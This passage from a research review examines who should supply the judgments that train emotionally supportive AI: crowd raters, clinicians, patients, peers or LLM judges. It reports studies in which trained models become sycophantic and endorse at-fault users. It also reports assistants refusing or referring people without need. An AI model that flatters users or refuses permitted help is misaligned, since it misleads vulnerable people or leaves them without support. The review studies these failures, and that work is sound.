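Training three of the models on cold, blunt rewrites of the same replies did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the training process itself was probably not the cause. Length did not explain the loss either. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for this still left a gap of 7.0 points on plain questions.

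Ibrahim and colleagues used no raters or reward model, so their result shows what can happen when one particular training method makes a model warmer. Most of their tests also had a correct answer, although they found early signs that warm models affirm users too much when giving personal advice.

The therapist persona that Chi and colleagues tested soothed more but endorsed slightly less, which is evidence that warmth does not have to bring agreement. The two may therefore rise together by default but separate when the instructions or training examples call for one without the other.

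### Newer tests closer to emotional support

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether human raters really do prefer agreement. The researchers, who work at Meta, used an LLM to grade how far each reply in three public datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

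| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the message | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. In every dataset, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. This weakens the simple claim that human raters teach models to flatter.

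The last column is the most relevant to emotional support because it covers people who have misjudged a quarrel or a moral question. In these cases, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. The datasets contain different messages and replies, so the raters may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether people prefer agreement, depending on whose preferences it collects and how it asks for them.

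The same team tested AI feedback, in which an LLM supplies the judgments. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for 20 attractive-sounding values, and did not mention sycophancy. For "supportiveness", Claude Opus wrote that the judge should reward replies that "validate their views" and penalise those that "challenge the user's position".

The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value. On average, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points. The researchers had picked these values because they expected problems, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. Even so, a written standard that replaces lay raters can contain the same confusion between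 validation and endorsement.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give emotional support. LLMs played the users, and the reward was each simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50% and kept everything else the same.

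They then gave the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers hardly changed this figure. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

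The trained models still distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but they endorsed both groups more readily. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they didn't, so asking hardly helped.

This differs from the result of Williams and colleagues, whose model singled out susceptible users. Zhang and colleagues' model usually couldn't distinguish the users who wanted validation from those who didn't. When the researchers included each user's goal in the training, most of this model's endorsements also went to the users who wanted validation.

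In another version, Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reactions with an LLM's rating of the whole conversation. The LLM was not told what the user wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Models trained with 50% validation-seekers still endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty 13 points more than models trained with none did. The gap was 17 points under the original reward. The conversations showed how pleased the user sounded, which probably influenced the LLM's ratings. Human observers who read whole conversations could be misled in the same way.

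The experiment shows that a preference held by a minority of users can change how a model responds to everyone. But it used simulated users and mostly one small model. It also tested a different problem from the one in the worked example, since the simulated users rewarded endorsement, whereas the raters in the example failed to notice it.

### From rating studies to commercial assistants

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise AI for people's wellbeing, calls sycophancy a predictable result of preference labels that reward affirmation. The experiments support this when the labels do reward affirmation. It is an inference that the raters companies hire reward affirmation in supportive conversations, or that they miss calm endorsement as often as Chi and colleagues' participants did. None of these studies compared reward-model scores for two supportive replies that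 differed only in whether they endorsed the user's account.

Companies also don't rely on lay preferences alone. OpenAI says it rewards correct answers, helpfulness, safety, being liked by users, and following its Model Spec, a written set of principles that discourages sycophancy. Claude 2's reward model combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. Some developers use clinicians' judgments, which the next section covers.

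A fairly small extra penalty could be enough. In the worked example, taking off another 0.3 points for endorsement would make the shorter reply win again. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in theory, penalising agreement with false beliefs is the least disruptive way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. But such agreement is hard to detect, especially when a reply only implies it. When Zhang and colleagues tried penalising endorsement, the results varied between training runs.

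Sycophantic replies can also have causes other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short profile of the user before a message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. A sycophantic answer from a commercial assistant is therefore weak evidence about the people who rated its training data.

Recent assistants still err towards agreement. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely withheld validation that the user deserved. When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, all eight withheld deserved validation more often. The rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This was the effect of an instruction, not a change in training, but a reward that penalised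 all agreement could plausibly have the same effect.

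## Who should supply the judgments that train supportive AI?

No single group can supply all the judgments. Clinicians are best placed to recognise danger, and users know whether a reply made them feel understood. Language models can check cheaply for particular behaviours, but only after experts have defined the behaviours and tested the checks. Researchers have begun to combine these sources, though a language model still made most of the judgments in the main attempts.

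| Judge | Can see best | Tends to miss or distort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Danger, wrong advice, questions that the reply should have asked | How the reply feels to this person | $60 to $300 an hour in the studies below |
| Patients and other users | Whether they felt understood, whether the advice fits their life | Medical errors, agreement that suits them | Modest pay, but slow recruitment and a duty to protect them |
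| Peers who have had similar problems | How a reply reads to someone in that position | Cases unlike their own | Nothing for forum votes, more for careful ratings |
| LLM judges | Visible behaviours, such as asking a question | Subtle faults, because they score generously | Very low |

### Therapists' preferences at scale

A preference dataset needs tens of thousands of choices, more than most research teams can pay therapists to make. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 pairs. They collected 26,483 messages from people seeking counselling and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, answer each one as a therapist.

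The team's social work and psychiatry experts wrote seven principles for a good reply: empathy, relevance, clarity, avoiding harm, helping the person explore their feelings, supporting their autonomy, and recognising how ready they are to change. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle, and the reply with the higher average became the preferred one.

The preferences are therefore GPT-4o's judgments, based on experts' principles. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs. They agreed with GPT-4o's choice 92% and 85% of the time, and with each other 87% of the time. But the dataset includes only pairs whose average scores differed by at least a full point, so these were the easier cases. None of the principles covers whether a reply endorses the user's account of a quarrel, so two replies that differ only in that respect might never have been included as a pair.

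Training on this data raised a small Llama 3.1 model's win rate against GPT-4o from 29% to 87%, and from 19% to 77% when the researchers asked for replies of similar length. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, but the two therapists reached the same verdict in 82.5% of a further 200 and clearly preferred the trained model. Without a length limit, they found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's.

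One of the paper's examples shows a limit of the principles. The writer had feared that strangers were poisoning them and that relatives would kill them. The trained model and GPT-4o both sympathised and asked about other symptoms, but neither suggested a medical assessment. Zhang, Eack and Chen present the trained model's reply as the better one because it acknowledges more of the writer's feelings and explores more. Both models were playing a therapist, so a referral may have seemed out of place, but a chatbot can't do the assessment itself. The researchers say a therapist should review such replies before any client sees them.

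### Rubrics written by physicians

Experts can also write criteria for judging replies to a particular message and have a model grade the replies. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 invented health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. An LLM decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out the 610 conversations about mental health. An LLM proposed candidates, and three licensed clinicians voted on them without seeing its labels. Of the 20 models tested, the top five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored between 0.61 and 0.63, too close to rank, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18. Newer models did not always score higher. Kimi K3 scored 0.57, below the earlier Kimi K2.6 at 0.63.

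HealthBench is a test, but a developer could use similar rubrics to score replies during training. That would require more material on crises, since only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, compared with 112 about mental health around pregnancy and birth. Flathers and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model is safe or effective for mental health support.

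### Objections to relying on clinicians

Schools of therapy differ over what a good reply is. Suppose someone writes that they haven't driven since a crash. A cognitive behavioural therapist might suggest sitting in the parked car for five minutes. A psychodynamic therapist, who looks for the roots of a feeling, might ask what the crash brought back. A person-centred therapist might put the person's fear into words and let them decide what to talk about next.

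If a developer pools ratings from all three, and each therapist prefers their own approach, the three replies will get similar scores. The reward model will then learn to score replies on qualities all the raters like, such as warmth. Jafari and colleagues, whose psychiatrists disagreed widely about replies to people in crisis, conclude that expert feedback may not be the stable standard that training methods assume. A developer can reduce the problem by using one approach for a given product, but someone has to decide which approach to use.

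Professional caution can also lead to needless referrals. A clinician who rates a reply loses nothing if it sends the person to a therapist, but the person may have been on a waiting list for months. Some evidence counts against this worry. In the CounselBench study, GPT-4 often declined to help, and the professionals often called its weak answers unconstructive. Physicians' rubrics can also penalise refusals. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer ten of the HealthBench-Psych conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about patients, and scored close to zero or below on them.

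The objection with the best evidence is that clinicians are not the users. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese oncologists and their patients, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists and 20 people with cancer rated both sets of replies. The table shows how many replies they rated in the top two of five categories for empathy:

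| Type of message and raters | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or results, rated by oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or results, rated by patients | 62% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment, rated by oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Deciding on treatment, rated by patients | 70% | 17% |

For both types of message, the oncologists found GPT-4's replies more empathic, while the patients found the physicians' replies more empathic. A developer who asked only oncologists to judge empathy would have trained the model towards replies that these patients found less empathic.

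### What patients notice

The same patients trusted GPT-4's explanations as much as the physicians', rating about 78% of each as at least moderately trustworthy. On treatment decisions, they gave that rating to 93% of the physicians' replies and 51% of GPT-4's.

The oncologists rated 98% of the physicians' replies on treatment and 97% of GPT-4's as fully accurate, so their ratings don't explain this distrust. Patients also thought GPT-4's replies to these messages were much less complete than the physicians'. Perhaps GPT-4 gave general information when patients wanted someone to help them decide. Only 20 patients took part, and each rated hundreds of replies, so a few people's tastes could have influenced the results.

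German patients rated ChatGPT more favourably. For *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 100 questions from a public website where specialists answer patients. Sixty-four patients and 15 physicians rated both sets of answers blind. Patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and 4.04 for usefulness, compared with 2.70 and 2.98 for the specialists. The physicians also preferred ChatGPT, including for correctness.

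Sixteen of ChatGPT's 100 answers contained advice that at least one of three physicians thought was potentially harmful. The physicians rated those answers less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients rated both groups about equally useful. One answer was harmful because large gallstones carry a higher risk of cancer, which few patients would know.

This is a good reason not to let patients' ratings decide what is safe, but the contrast is partly a result of the study's design. The physicians assessed both harm and usefulness, while nobody asked the patients about harm. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of three physicians saw a danger. The physicians also judged harmful advice to be less common in ChatGPT's answers than in the specialists'.

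In both studies, patients rated answers to other people's messages. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots*, Arbanas, Periša and colleagues (2025) asked 89 psychiatric outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina to put their own questions to ChatGPT and a Croatian chatbot. The patients were more satisfied with their psychiatrist's answers about their disorder (4.67 out of 5) than with either chatbot's (3.66 each). None thought the chatbots were more knowledgeable than their psychiatrist. The patients knew who was answering, had only one exchange with each chatbot for the study, and were already attending the psychiatrist's clinic, so their ratings reflect their relationship with the psychiatrist as much as the quality of the information.

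The three studies may conflict less than they appear to. The German specialists answered strangers on a website, while some of the Chinese oncologists and all of the Balkan psychiatrists answered their own patients. Patients may like a chatbot's writing more than a stranger's but still prefer a professional who knows them. The German study is the closest of the three to how companies usually collect preferences, which is by asking people to judge single, unlabelled replies to other people's messages.

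Patients are also the only judges who know whether advice is practical for them. Other judges may think "talk it over with your manager" is sensible advice until the patient explains that the manager is the problem.

### Peers as judges

Peers may notice things that a clinician has only read about, such as how it feels to be given a helpline number for the fifth time. So far, researchers have mostly used peers' judgments indirectly, through forum votes.

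*PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps people write replies on a Reddit-like site. Its language models learned from replies on r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the community's votes determined which replies counted as better. Paid raters then compared further replies to refine the model that writes drafts. In an earlier evaluation, people preferred the tool's revision to the original reply 82% of the time.

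This is some evidence that a model can learn from votes to write replies people like. It doesn't show that the replies are safer or more helpful. As in other forum data, a useful question may get few votes. Voters also need not have experienced the problem.

The 15 participants in the PeerPen study had used online mental health communities, but eight mostly read without replying. They rated the comments they had just posted with the tool's help, so they were not independent judges. They worried that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt replies written entirely by people. Recruiting peers was also hard, as several communities refused to let the researchers advertise because their members were vulnerable.

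In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forum users' top-voted comments on posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline, with advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters had experience of giving advice, such as in teaching, fitness coaching or counselling, and did not know who had written what. They ranked both models above the top-voted comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

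These raters were not peers who had had the same problem, and the forum is not about mental illness. But the study shows that what raters are asked can matter as much as who they are. In a second experiment, the researchers edited human comments and GPT-4o's advice. The edited human comments did best when raters chose the best advice overall, and the edited GPT-4o advice did best when they chose the most beneficial advice in the long run. Edits guided by the experienced advisers made the advice less sycophantic but did not consistently make raters prefer it, so training on those preferences alone would do little to encourage this improvement.

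### Why studies of LLM judges disagree

LLM judges are attractive mainly because they cost far less than experts. In the MentalBench study by Badawi and colleagues, experts took 80 to 170 hours to rate 1,000 conversations with ten replies each. At the hourly rates in this section, a single set of ratings would cost about $5,000 to $50,000.

Li and colleagues found that LLMs were poor substitutes for the professionals who rated answers in CounselBench. Nine models received the same answers and instructions as the professionals. Most scored the answers too generously, and all nine gave every author the best possible toxicity rating or close to it. Most also failed to find any of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or false.

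The researchers then tested eight judges on the questions written to provoke six particular faults. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a judge's alarms that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of real faults it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.50, where a perfect judge scores 1. The fault rates that the experts reported average about 26%, so a judge that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.42, and one that flagged nothing would be right about 74% of the time. Claude's F1 is only a little better than if it had flagged everything, and its accuracy of 70% is lower than if it had flagged nothing.

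By contrast, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, and separately Reese and colleagues, found LLMs close to human raters on narrower judgments, such as whether a reply asked a question or suggested professional help. They did not find this for whether a reply dismissed feelings or embellished a delusion.

These results make sense if LLMs are good at finding what is plainly in the text but worse at judging whether it is appropriate. Any reader can see that "Have you told anyone about this?" is a question, but whether "he's probably avoiding you" is an unsupported assumption depends on what the user has said and how much evidence the rater expects. The CounselBench judges had a definition and an example for each fault, so definitions alone don't solve this. Experts also disagree about some of the same faults, which limits how well any judge can score.

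Badawi and colleagues give the most detailed account of what LLMs can judge. They compared four LLM judges with three experts trained in psychiatry on seven attributes. Consistency, a form of intraclass correlation, measures how closely a judge's ranking of the nine models matched the experts' ranking. Inflation is how much higher the judge scored the models than the experts did on a five-point scale. The last column shows how widely the experts' average scores varied across the models.

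| Attribute | Consistency, lowest to highest judge | Inflation | Range of experts' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.20 to 4.72 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.07 to 4.89 |
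| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

LLMs were most reliable on guidance and informativeness. They also ranked models well for empathy, but with wide margins of error and the most inflated scores. The researchers conclude that people still need to judge safety. That is sensible, but consistency may also have been low because the experts thought nearly all the models were safe (last column), which left little difference for an LLM to detect. A fair test of safety judgments would need more unsafe replies.

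Even the good results support training less than they appear to, because consistency was measured on each model's average over 1,000 conversations, while a reward has to be accurate for single replies. On single replies, the judges' guidance scores seem to have typically differed from the experts' by a point or more.

Adding more LLM judges doesn't necessarily help. Reese and colleagues found that their best single judge did slightly better than a jury of three. In HealthBench-Psych, three judges from different companies ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order, though one gave noticeably higher scores than the other two. Their agreement doesn't show that the ranking was right, because the nine CounselBench judges also agreed with one another about toxicity, and the experts disagreed with all of them.

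### Combining judges

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to balance users' wishes with safety. The team surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years, 63% of whom gave empathy the highest priority. The researchers turned 150 of the surveys into profiles listing each person's diagnosis, treatment, views on AI and therapy preferences.

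The people themselves never rated a reply. GPT-5 played 100 of them to rank replies for training, and the other 50 to judge the results. It ranked replies for safety in the same way. The researchers then trained a small Mistral model on empathy alone or on empathy and safety with equal weight. The table shows how often each version won against six other models:

| Training | Wins on empathy | Wins on safety |
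|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Adding safety to the training therefore reduced empathy somewhat, at least as rated by GPT-5. When the researchers trained another version on safety and five qualities of good therapy, it scored higher than the original model on safety, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

Six clinicians, paid $300 an hour, compared that last version with the original model on 100 messages and preferred the trained one on every criterion. But they hardly agreed about which reply was better overall (kappa = 0.05) and agreed only slightly more about safety (0.18). They also never compared the two versions in the table, so no human has confirmed the trade-off between empathy and safety.

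Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that safety should be a hard limit, but equal weighting does not create one, because a very warm reply can still score well overall when it is unsafe. Suppose reply A scores 9 out of 10 with users and 3 for safety, while reply B scores 5 and 6. Their averages are 6 and 5.5, so A ranks higher. If clinicians set a minimum safety score of 5, A is excluded regardless of its user score. The minimum should also exclude replies that refuse or refer people without reason. Otherwise, a developer could meet it by making the chatbot useless.

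A fuller scheme would ask each judge a question that judge can answer. Suppose a user writes, "I've stopped going to my evening class because everyone there thinks I'm stupid." Clinicians would decide in advance what a safe reply must not do and which signs of danger it must follow up. Trained coders, or an LLM they had tested against their own labels, would check whether the reply states as fact that the classmates look down on the user. The user would say whether they felt understood. Two weeks later, the developer would ask the user how they were and whether they had gone back to the class.

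Researchers have tried parts of this combination. In PsyCoPref and HealthBench, experts set the standard and an LLM applies it, and OpenAI has used clinicians' ratings alongside other signals. None of the training studies in this section tested the full combination or followed users to see whether they were better off.

Follow-up would be too slow and noisy to score individual replies, because someone may return to the class for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot. It is better suited to comparing two versions of an assistant. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.1. A developer couldn't run one for every update, but a few such trials could show which quicker judgments predict that people will be better off. The developer could then give those judgments more weight in training.
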